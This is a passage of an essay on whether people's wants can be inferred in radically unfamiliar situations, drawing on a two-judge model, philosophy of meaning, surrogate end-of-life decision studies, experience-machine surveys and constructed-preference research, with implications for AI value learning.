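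Alexander thinks people can agree about clear cases of happiness while meaning different things by the word. Researchers who ask people to rate their lives from worst to best find that the Scandinavian countries are happiest, while those who ask about positive emotions get Latin America and those who ask about meaning get African countries. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word from clear cases like this one. They don't tell her whether happiness is a good life overall or a lot of positive emotion, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. If she is later asked whether a satisfied but unemotional Finn is happier than a cheerful but less satisfied Costa Rican, she will have an opinion, but another child taught from the same examples may have the opposite one.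 They might have agreed about almost everything until then and never noticed the difference.

A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Let judges A and B rate possible lives by two goods, x and y, for example how pleasant a life is and how meaningful. A's rating is 0.7x + 0.3y and B's is 0.3x + 0.7y. Among the lives on offer, x and y are normally distributed with equal variance, and their correlation is c. The correlation between the two judges' ratings is then

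r = (0.42 + 0.58c) / (0.58 + 0.42c).

If both judges compare two lives picked at random, the chance that they prefer the same one is 1 − arccos(r)/π. We can see why by drawing every possible difference between two lives as a point on a plane, scaled so that all directions are equally likely. Each judge's ratings split the plane in half along a line through the centre. The judges disagree only in the two wedges between their lines, which cover arccos(r)/π of the plane.

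Suppose also that Carla gives both goods equal weight, and that each judge predicts her choices by asking which life they would prefer themselves.

| Correlation of x and y | Correlation of the judges' ratings | A and B agree | Each judge is right about Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 94% | 97% |
| 0 | 0.72 | 76% | 88% |
| −0.9 | −0.50 | 33% | 67% |

The judges are the same in every row, but they disagree about only one pair in 17 in the top row and two pairs in three in the bottom row. The disagreements in the top row are usually about two lives that both judges think are almost equally good, so the judges could easily attribute them to carelessness.

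When A and B agree in this example, they are always right about Carla, because her rating is the average of theirs. This supports consulting people with different values. But their agreement is reliable only because Carla's values lie between theirs. If she cared even more about pleasure than A does, both judges could confidently choose the wrong life for her.

The model also separates two claims that are easy to run together. One is about extreme cases when x and y still go together, which is the literal meaning of tails coming apart. Let A pick the best of a great many lives with c at 0.9. By B's standards that life will be, on average, 98 per cent as far above an ordinary life as B's own favourite, so B has little to complain about. A commenter on the essay identified this effect as regression to the mean. The more serious claim is that the options themselves may change, so that more of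 one good means less of the other. If each unit of x costs a unit of y and there is one unit to spend, A will spend it all on x. B values that at 0.3 and could have had 0.7, so B gets 43 per cent of what was possible. (This counts a life with neither good as zero. The loss would usually be smaller if each extra unit of a good added less than the one before.)

Alexander seems to have had this more serious claim in mind. He doubts his own metaphor because people with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, while one moral system's ideal world may be abominable by the standards of another. He offers the Bay Area's train map instead. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch needn't care which train she is on. After West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

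*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that good things go together in ordinary life because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. People with very different values therefore agree that these are good. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what you want matters will both want to cure malaria. As people run out of useful things to secure and begin to shape lives directly, they lose this reason to agree. A life designed for pleasure alone might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any wants left, which would have no value to someone who cares about satisfying wants. In the model's terms, x and y go together because they share causes, and technology could let people increase one without the other.

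The essay adds that some present agreement results from pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government pushed hard against it. In 1890 the church's president had a revelation that it should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement produced this way can be sincere and still depend on the pressure.

Good things conflict in ordinary life too, which weakens Alexander's claim that they generally go together. A parent who takes a better-paid job may see less of the children, and voters have to choose between lower taxes and better hospitals. Most choices that people think hard about are of this kind, since nobody agonises over a job that is better in every way. But this doesn't weaken the claim about disagreement, because the model predicts that people will disagree wherever goods conflict, whether or not the situation is strange,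 and they do disagree about politics. The model also predicts that people will agree about some very strange situations, as long as every consideration points the same way, which is why de Font-Reaulx could be so sure about the scorpion.

Observers can also learn from ordinary conflicts how a person weighs one good against another. Someone who has seen A turn down two promotions to be home by five knows something about how A weighs money against time, and can use it to predict A's choice between new amounts of the two. Observers who have learned each other's weights can therefore predict better than the table suggests, but they lose that advantage when an option includes a good they have never seen anyone weigh.

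### Why past agreement leaves new cases open

Alexander's two children learned one word from the same examples and went on to use it differently. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke described an extreme form of this problem, which he found in Wittgenstein. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that she has always meant addition by "plus". Perhaps she meant "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum she has done fits both operations. She can't settle this by recalling the rule she learned, because the sceptic can ask the same question about the words in the rule. She can't point to the answers she is inclined to give either, because some of those would be mistakes.

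The word "wants" has more plausible rival meanings than "plus" does. When we say that a man running after a bus wants to catch it, we might mean that he is choosing to, that he would still choose to after thinking it over, or that he will be glad once he is on board. All three are true of him, so we don't have to choose between them. But the meanings disagree if he is offered the button for permanent bliss. He refuses, and would refuse again after thinking it over, but he would be entirely content if someone pressed it for him. Our earlier uses of "wants" don't settle whether he wants what the button offers, because they all fit either answer.

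Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in the 1940s. One of his examples was a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Speakers have no rule for whether such an animal is still a cat, because they never needed one. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. People can make "heap" precise by deciding how many grains it takes, but they can't decide in advance about circumstances nobody has thought of.

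A commenter on Alexander's essay quoted the example of a robot that represents the world as a grid of coloured cells and whose goal is that there should be no blue ones. The real world isn't such a grid, so it's unclear what the robot wants. If some human wants similarly rest on a mistaken or simplified picture of the world, there may be no settled want for observers to find in situations where that picture no longer works.

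Kripke's puzzle applies to every word and every sum, including cases that nobody doubts in practice, so it cannot by itself show that unfamiliar cases are special. Waismann's point is more useful here because it predicts trouble only where the circumstances that people took for granted no longer hold.

Kripke's own response to the sceptic was that no fact about the woman alone makes 125 the right answer, and that we count her as meaning addition because her answers match those the rest of us would give. If "wants" works the same way, agreement is part of what makes an attribution correct, and when people disagree about a new case there may be no right answer. This is close to Armstrong's view that preferences are interpretations. The water slide is different because where the tube lands doesn't depend on what people think, so they can all be wrong about it.

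### Can shared human nature settle new cases?

A natural reply is that people don't apply words to new cases at random. For example, nobody answers 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Human beings have similar brains, bodies and needs, and they learn in similar ways, so they find the same answers obvious. If these similarities are enough to make people agree on how to apply "plus" to new cases, they may also be enough for "wants".

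Shared human nature is enough in cases like the scorpion. But the Yasawans share that nature with everyone else and still judge accidents differently. Shared nature can also lead everyone to the same wrong answer, as it seems to do with the inner tube.

Human nature might guarantee that judges A and B both value x and y, but to keep them in agreement when the goods conflict, it would also have to give them almost the same weights. With x and y correlated at −0.9, the judges would need weights of about 0.51 and 0.49, instead of 0.7 and 0.3, to agree as often as they did when the correlation was 0.9. Evolution plausibly made nearly everyone care about both pleasure and meaning, but I know of no reason to think that it set the balance between them to within two percentage points.

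Forethought makes a similar argument about ideals. Two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones no one has had yet, and on what kinds of brain or computer could have them. The essay argues that if there are no objective moral facts, shared human preferences are "extremely underpowered" to produce that much agreement. This is a strong claim, but it applies to a strict standard, which is agreement on very nearly the best possible future. An AI that only had to avoid outcomes everybody would hate could rely on human nature much more.

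### Would two people's values also come apart?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why an argument about AI values wouldn't also apply between humans. The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks that value is fragile. He argues that if a powerful AI remade the world according to values that left out one thing we care about, the result could be worthless. Without our dislike of boredom, for example, the AI might repeat a single perfect experience forever. In the standard example, the AI turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith asks whether the result would be any better for you than paperclips if your neighbour's values were made consistent and then imposed on the whole universe.

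He points out that several of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life inside a machine that simulated it, both futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, often read the same blogs and think in similar ways. But taken to the limit, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it of life. Many people's values are also partly selfish. Bob wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself, and further thought might not change that.

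Carlsmith accepts that people have far more in common with each other than with an AI, but he calls the idea that most people would converge after reflection a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a companion to Forethought's essay, gives some reason to doubt that this common ground is enough. It argues that most plausible moral views count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. If so, people with slightly different views would be aiming for different narrow ranges of futures.

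Even so, Carlsmith thinks a great many people, if given control of the universe, would produce something much better than paperclips. He also doubts that imagining each person as its ruler is a good way to judge anyone. People have lived together partly through shared norms and partly because nobody has had that much power, rather than by having identical values.

Readers argued about the essay in a thread that opens with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. One objected that if other people's values were so dangerous, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, and it doesn't seem to be. Another answered that ordinary life is where people's concerns overlap, since almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the air. The second reader seems right, so living together peacefully under present conditions is weak evidence about a world in which one person could get everything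 they wanted.

A more promising reply is that people care about what others want. If part of what I want is that you get what you want, our values can't separate completely, or, as one reader put it, the tails are "tied together". Suppose that, of the two judges, A gives weight w to B's rating and 1 − w to their own. With the fixed budget, A still spends everything on x until w passes one half, so a weaker concern for B changes nothing. It would do more good for A to leave part of the budget for B to spend. The reader who proposed the tie also doubted that everyone would still care about others after long reflection.

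Others in the thread suspected that people differ less than their moral theories do. People disagree sharply when surveyed about whether it is right to endanger one life to save ten, but perhaps they would act much more alike if they were responsible for the decision. On this view, the theories are mostly rationalisations, and people would revise them rather than follow them to a horrifying end. This is plausible and would explain why so few utilitarians behave strangely. However, those who suggested it offered no data, and shared instincts are most likely to guide people in situations like those in which the instincts developed.

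People may also be able to live with their differences. One reader imagined a world in which people want good food for themselves and care nothing for anyone else, yet would still gladly build a machine that fed everybody. Forethought describes a larger bargain, in which people with conventional values get the Milky Way, total utilitarians get the other galaxies, and both come close to the best future they can imagine. Such bargains depend less on desire attribution, because the parties can speak for themselves and no observer has to guess their weights. But the parties still have to know what they want from a future very different from the lives they have led.

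## Do people know what others would want when offered a radically different life?

When an American patient is too ill to decide and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. The choice may be whether to spend months on a ventilator, or whether to be kept alive without ever being able to think again. Few real decisions are further from ordinary life, and researchers have spent decades testing how well relatives predict patients' choices.

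Researchers can't ask unconscious patients whether their relatives were right, so they use hypothetical cases. People say what treatment they would want if, for example, a stroke had left them in a coma for months. A surrogate, the person who would decide for them, separately predicts their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. However, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, list a study of 300 pairs in which the odds of a correct prediction were nearly twice as high if the patient had talked to the surrogate in detail.

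### What counts as a good score

How impressive 68 per cent is depends on how well a stranger could predict the patient's choices. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) compares it with random guessing, which would be right half the time when there are two options. But a stranger can often beat random guessing by always giving the most popular answer.

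In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) put four choices about treating an imagined stroke to 200 patients who had come to an emergency department for something other than a stroke. They then put the same choices to the people who had come with the patients. Each choice was between the standard clot-dissolving drug and an alternative. In the last one, the alternative was a trial with an unusual design, in which the chance of receiving each treatment shifts as results come in.

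| Alternative to the drug | Surrogate matched patient | Expected by chance | Kappa | Surrogate's certainty (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 95% | 0.18 | 8.4 |
| Procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 86% | 0.07 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary trial | 74% | 71% | 0.11 | 7.8 |
| Trial with shifting odds | 49% | 50% | −0.02 | 7.5 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, calculated as (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the top row, 97.5 per cent of patients and the same share of surrogates preferred the drug to nothing. If we paired them at random, they would match 0.975² + 0.025² of the time, or about 95 per cent. The actual pairs matched 96 per cent of the time, so knowing the patient barely improved agreement.

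Bryant and colleagues think kappa is misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and for some purposes they are right. Like Kenny's measure of consensus, kappa mainly tests whether surrogates know how one patient differs from another, and knowing a want that nearly everybody shares raises it little. Surrogates needed to know those differences in the bottom row, where 58 per cent of patients wanted the trial and 42 per cent did not. They did no better than a coin toss, yet their average certainty was less than a point lower than in the top row.

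*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a rule about Americans in general that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment that gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. On the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent, so years of knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the surrogates did better than their usual 68 per cent because these scenarios were easier, with conditions and treatments that the public had heard of.

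### Extreme cases can be easy

People often make their worst predictions about each other's wishes in less extreme conditions, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole problem. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over and their partners. If an accident or illness left them incapacitated and doctors thought recovery unlikely, 94.6 per cent would forgo all life-prolonging measures. Of their partners, 81.3 per cent predicted this correctly, 8.4 per cent were wrong, and the rest said they had no idea. When asked whether the person would want resuscitation in their present state of health, 27.3 per cent of partners were wrong. Partners did worst on how much the person cared about choosing where to die, with 41.8 per cent wrong, although most people know what it is like to be at home or in a hospital.

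Partners can predict what someone would want in a hopeless coma without special insight, because the situation, though unfamiliar, leaves little to weigh and nearly everyone gives the same answer. Answering "forgo" for every person would have been more accurate than the partners were. People vary widely in how much they care about where they die, even though that choice is familiar. This fits the model in the previous section, where agreement depended on whether the goods conflicted and not on how unfamiliar the options were.

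On this account, wishes about dementia should be harder to predict than wishes about coma, since a person with dementia may still enjoy company or music. The evidence is mixed. In one study that Clayton and colleagues list, husbands predicted their wives' wishes correctly 69 per cent of the time overall but 59 per cent of the time for Alzheimer's disease. In another, surrogates were right 71 per cent of the time for severe dementia and 36 per cent for stroke. A third found surrogates less accurate about severe stroke and coma than about the patient's current health. The studies used different questionnaires and scoring, and some scenarios left more doubt than others about what the patient's life would be like.

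That doubt may explain some of the errors. In a very small experiment in the same list, with 14 pairs, some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others only heard a description. All of those who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. Perhaps patients and surrogates who only hear a description imagine different things, and nobody can make a video of permanent bliss to show them.

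Surrogates also draw on their own preferences when predicting a relative's. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, asked 90 pairs of relatives in Saudi Arabia to rank 47 statements about the end of life, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking and at 0.42 with the relative's. The second correlation fell to 0.26 once the researchers controlled for the predictor's own views. So part of the predictors' accuracy came from having views similar to their relatives'. As simulation theory predicts, accuracy from this source should shrink as the person becomes less like the predictor.

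### Can a computer do better?

Several groups have tried to replace or assist surrogates with a program. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey. They predicted whether someone would want resuscitation with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy, and even the model that used only demographic data was more accurate than the person's partner. This is modest progress, since predicting that everyone wanted resuscitation would have been right 63.3 per cent of the time in Meier and colleagues' sample.

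Language models can learn from a person's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 sample answers from 50 simulated cancer patients who were trading survival against health and cost. Its accuracy on new questions was 53 per cent after five sample answers, 64 per cent after ten and about 70 per cent after 28. It did better when the two treatments differed more clearly. Their second experiment, reported in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, found 80 per cent accuracy with only five sample answers, this time from 605 simulated kidney patients. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may well score higher. But the kidney patients' answers came from a statistical formula with separate weights for each patient, so every patient was built to have settled wants, which real patients may not have.

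Better models would also need evidence to work from. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against proposals to train a language model on one patient's messages and records. If those records reveal what the patient wanted, people can read them directly, and if they don't, the model can only produce a plausible guess. This argument is slightly too simple, because a model might combine many weak clues that no relative would have time to read. But it is a serious objection for radical options, since most people's records contain no clue about how they would weigh a life unlike any they have known.

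Predictions are also hard to check. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a patient who dies can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may no longer think as they did before. About 30 per cent of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. All the accuracy figures above compare a prediction with what a healthy or at least competent person says about an imagined future, so they don't show whether that person would say the same once in that situation.

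### Would most people want to live to 120?

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, a 2013 survey of 2,012 American adults, is the most useful evidence on how people predict a radical choice for strangers rather than relatives. Pew described medical treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. In response, 38 per cent said they personally would want the treatments and 56 per cent said they would not, but 68 per cent said most people would want them and 27 per cent said most would not.

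Suppose an AI learned what people want from respondents' answers about most people. Excluding those who gave no answer, about 72 per cent say most people want the treatment, but only 40 per cent would say yes for themselves. Suppose also that each respondent guesses whether a random stranger wants the treatment, based on their view of most people. Two respondents would then agree 60 per cent of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), but a respondent would be right about the stranger only 46 per cent of the time (0.72 × 0.40 + 0.28 × 0.60), slightly less often than a coin flip.

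Consulting more judges makes accuracy worse here, although it usually cancels out individual errors. A large panel deciding by majority vote would say yes about everyone and be right only 40 per cent of the time. An AI trained on these attributions would therefore become more confident and less accurate as its data grew.

At least 24 per cent of the sample refused the offer themselves but thought most people would accept it, because the 56 per cent who refused and the 68 per cent who expected most people to accept add up to 124 per cent. So the respondents weren't simply projecting their own wishes. They seem to have relied on something like a shared theory that people want to live as long as they can. That theory is good for predicting how people react to ordinary dangers, such as an oncoming bus, but it doesn't fit the majority who refused this offer.

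But perhaps the judges were right and the self-reports were wrong. Saying no to an interviewer has no consequences, and people might accept the treatment if a doctor offered it and their friends were already taking it. Shalowitz and colleagues cite evidence that many Americans would want life-saving treatment for even a 1 per cent chance of an acceptable life, which is hard to reconcile with turning down decades of extra life. More than half of the respondents had never heard of the idea, and Pew Research Center deliberately left vague how healthy an average 120-year-old would be, so some may have pictured forty more years of frailty. In a later American survey by Donner and colleagues, *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), most people did want to live to 120 or beyond when they were promised good health.

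This reply makes it less certain that the judges were wrong, but it doesn't show that they were right. If people's answers change when they are promised good health, then "living to 120" covers more than one option, and observers have to guess which one a stranger has in mind. A survey would help if it described one version precisely and asked people both what they want and what they think others want.

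### Experience machines and uploaded minds

The button for permanent bliss resembles a machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 77 per cent said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would.

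Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked American students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along by mistake and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 87 per cent if the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent if it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

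If the students had cared mainly about contact with reality, far more of them should have left, at least for Monaco. De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer whatever state they are already in, which could also account for many of the refusals in Nozick's version. A more flattering explanation is that the students were attached to the friends and projects they knew, real or not. On either account, an observer who knew exactly how much a woman valued pleasure and truth still couldn't predict her choice without knowing which life she would be leaving.

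People's answers also depend on how the experiences are delivered. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill in *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018), the share of people willing to have the experiences rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), found that 84 per cent refused Nozick's original offer for themselves. He then described a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine without knowing it, and asked which life would be best for her from now on. Opinion was almost evenly divided. The comparison shows that refusing the machine yourself is a poor guide to what you would recommend to someone else. It doesn't show that people want different things for others than for themselves, because Weijers changed both the person and the starting point.

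People disagree even about whether a person would survive mind uploading, which would copy their mind into a computer. In the PhilPapers survey, 27 per cent of philosophers thought that someone whose brain was replaced by a digital copy would survive, and 54 per cent thought that the person would die. Two observers who knew exactly how much a man wants to go on living could therefore still disagree about whether he wants to be uploaded.

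Researchers have mostly studied whether the general public thinks mind uploading is wrong. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo and colleagues asked 952 participants to judge a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer. Participants condemned him more if they were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, and less if they knew more science fiction. These are moral judgements, not guesses about what someone else would want, but people may find it hard to keep such reactions out of those guesses.

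### Whose view of disability counts?

Many people have already lived through some radical changes. Those who have gone from walking to using a wheelchair, or from good health to regular dialysis, tend to rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox in a 1999 paper of that name. In their interviews, 54 per cent of people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

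In *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* (2005), Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their mood several times a day for a week, rather than relying on interviews, where people may claim to be happier than they are. The two groups were about equally happy, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis predicted a much lower mood. The usual explanation is that outsiders think about the treatment or the wheelchair, forget that most of the day will be about other things, and underestimate how far people adapt. If so, outsiders agree with each other because they make the same mistake.

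Such mistakes can outweigh even a clear statement of what someone wants. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 6,000 people considered hypothetical unconscious 85-year-olds with a sudden severe illness. Even when the patient had written instructions asking for life-sustaining treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have falsely believed that life with dementia can't be good. Respondents who would want the treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for others.

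Some economists and philosophers object to treating the people who live with a condition as its only judges, because people also adapt to things that are bad for them, for instance by giving up hopes they can no longer fulfil. A prisoner's life doesn't become good because he has stopped wanting to go outside. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that we shouldn't dismiss disabled people's testimony on this ground unless we already have independent reason to think that disability makes life worse, because otherwise the objection assumes what it is meant to prove.

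Asking people who have lived both lives doesn't settle which one others would want. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith et al., 2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients would have given up considerably more of their remaining lives to avoid a colostomy than the current patients would, and answered much like people who had never had one. Former patients may remember it as worse than it was, or current patients may be making the best of it. An AI could therefore get different answers about the same condition depending on whether it asked current patients or either of the other two groups.

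### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't judge some options even for themselves. Her example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it, but you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one. Becoming one would also change what you care about, so you might come to enjoy drinking blood even though the idea revolts you now. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this.

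Under the usual theory of rational choice, you give each outcome a value, multiply each value by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul objects that you can't give being a vampire a value if its value depends on what it will be like for you. It is also unclear whether you should use the values you have now or those you would have afterwards. If Paul is right, a woman considering the offer may have no settled want for her friends to identify, however confident they are. Paul suggests that she could still choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

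Many critics answer that we can rely on the reports of people who have made the change. Some evidence suggests that this works for small things. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009) found that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date better from another woman's rating of the man than from his profile and photograph. An AI with millions of such reports might know better than you do how you would feel as a parent. Paul worries that if you deferred to that data, you would stop choosing on the basis of your own view of your life. The colostomy problem also applies to becoming a vampire, because everyone who can report on the change has already undergone it. The first person offered two hundred extra years of life, or permanent bliss, would have no reports to rely on.

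Another reply is that how an experience feels is often only a small part of what matters. People know they don't want to be eaten by a shark without having experienced it, and a man might refuse to become a vampire because he thinks it is wrong to drink people's blood. This seems right, and it limits Paul's argument to options whose appeal depends on what they would be like. Observers can often predict a refusal on moral or practical grounds even when neither they nor the chooser can imagine what the new life would be like.

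Richard Pettigrew accepts that we don't know how we would value a new life, but denies that this makes rational choice impossible. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats it as one more uncertainty. You can assign probabilities to the values you might place on being a parent or a vampire and take the average. He also proposes giving weights to the values of your past, present and future selves and combining them. Evidence could improve the probabilities, but it can't settle the weights. If a woman dreads the change now and would be delighted with it afterwards, an AI that knew this perfectly would still need a normative assumption about how much each attitude should count.

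## What happens when a choice needs a trade-off nobody has faced?

Nobody has had to choose whether to trade all memory of their children for two hundred extra years of life, but people will usually answer if you ask whether they would. They may be reporting a preference they already had, or they may be forming one as they answer, which psychologists call a constructed preference.

Baruch Fischhoff set out the two possibilities in a 1991 paper subtitled "Is there anything in there?" At one extreme, people have a ready answer to any question about what they want. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must derive everything else from them. He expected ready answers where a matter is familiar and much discussed, and where the outcomes are few, certain and easy to compare. The choice between tea and coffee meets these conditions, but the choice about two hundred years without the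 memories meets almost none.

Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that the answers people construct depend on how the question is asked. Researchers can test for this by rewording a question without changing its meaning, changing the order of the options, or asking for a price instead of a choice. A settled want should survive all of these, so a different answer is evidence against one. A consistent answer doesn't show as much, because people can work out the same answer each time they are asked. Everyone who adds 68 and 57 gets 125, for example, even if they have never done that sum before. People can therefore agree about a want that none of them had until they were asked.

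### Answers that depend on the question

The best-known test uses two bets worth almost the same on average. In one version, the safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The risky bet has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Many people choose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the risky one. In the first experiment, by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, 127 of 173 participants priced the risky bet higher every time they chose the safe one. The usual explanation is that people think about the chance of winning when they choose and the size of the prize when they name a price.

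These preference reversals have held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found them again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979 but replicated it. However, Chu and Chu (1990) found that reversals soon faded when participants' inconsistent choices lost them money in trades with the experimenters. Experience can evidently settle what people want, at least for small bets they can repeat, but nobody can repeat a choice like giving up their memories.

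Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the reversals, so constructed answers can be predictable to someone who knows how the question will be asked. This is a problem for value learning because an AI could predict both answers correctly and still not know which bet the person wants.

People's answers can also fail to change when they should. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This failure to account for quantity is called scope insensitivity. An AI that learned from the first group that a bird is worth four cents would expect people in the third group to offer $8,000 each.

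This result is more disputed than the reversals. The questionnaire also described the three losses as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the bird population, so respondents may have reasonably treated them all as small. Exxon, which was facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had paid for the research. Richard Carson's 1997 review found that most studies of this kind detected some response to scale. But a study can pass that test even if people offer only slightly more for a hundred times as many birds. People don't have to value each extra bird equally, but it is hard to believe that these averages reflect settled views that many people held about birds.

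Some trade-offs make people angry rather than inconsistent. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a million dollars on a five-year-old boy's liver transplant and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. If he had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking a long time. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) found that Israeli settlers and Palestinians who considered a concession unthinkable became more hostile to a peace deal when it also offered money.

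A refusal to trade is a kind of answer, and often easy to predict, but it may not be firm. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that many people who said they would never trade a value away changed their minds after thinking of counterexamples. The taboo also leaves observers with less evidence, because people who expect blame for weighing a life against money have good reason not to do it in public.

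### Dilemmas that were new to almost everyone

The studies so far mostly show disagreement between a person's own answers. The best evidence that agreement extends to unfamiliar choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car should kill if its brakes failed and it could not avoid both. Very few visitors can have thought about this question before. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of their decisions, from 233 countries and territories.

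Across the world, visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The car was 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means it spared the young in about three choices in four. Nearly half a million visitors also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these factors reversed any of the nine preferences that Awad and colleagues measured.

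The strength of the preferences varied much more. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included countries from Japan to Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster was mainly Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, while people in the Southern cluster cared less about saving humans over pets and more about saving women. People in countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to answer more like Americans. We would expect this if people partly rely on a theory they learned from their own society.

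*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used the same website to present three older dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. In Footbridge, the bystander must push a large man into its path. The 70,000 participants approved of sacrificing one person most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge, and this order was the same in all 42 countries.

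| Dilemma | Endorsed the sacrifice (average country) | Two random people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 69% |
| Loop | 72% | 60% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it (for Switch, 0.81² + 0.19²). So every country can rank the dilemmas in the same order while two people from the same country disagree about Footbridge as often as they agree. An observer who knows the order can predict that fewer people will endorse pushing than switching, but has little idea whether a particular stranger would push.

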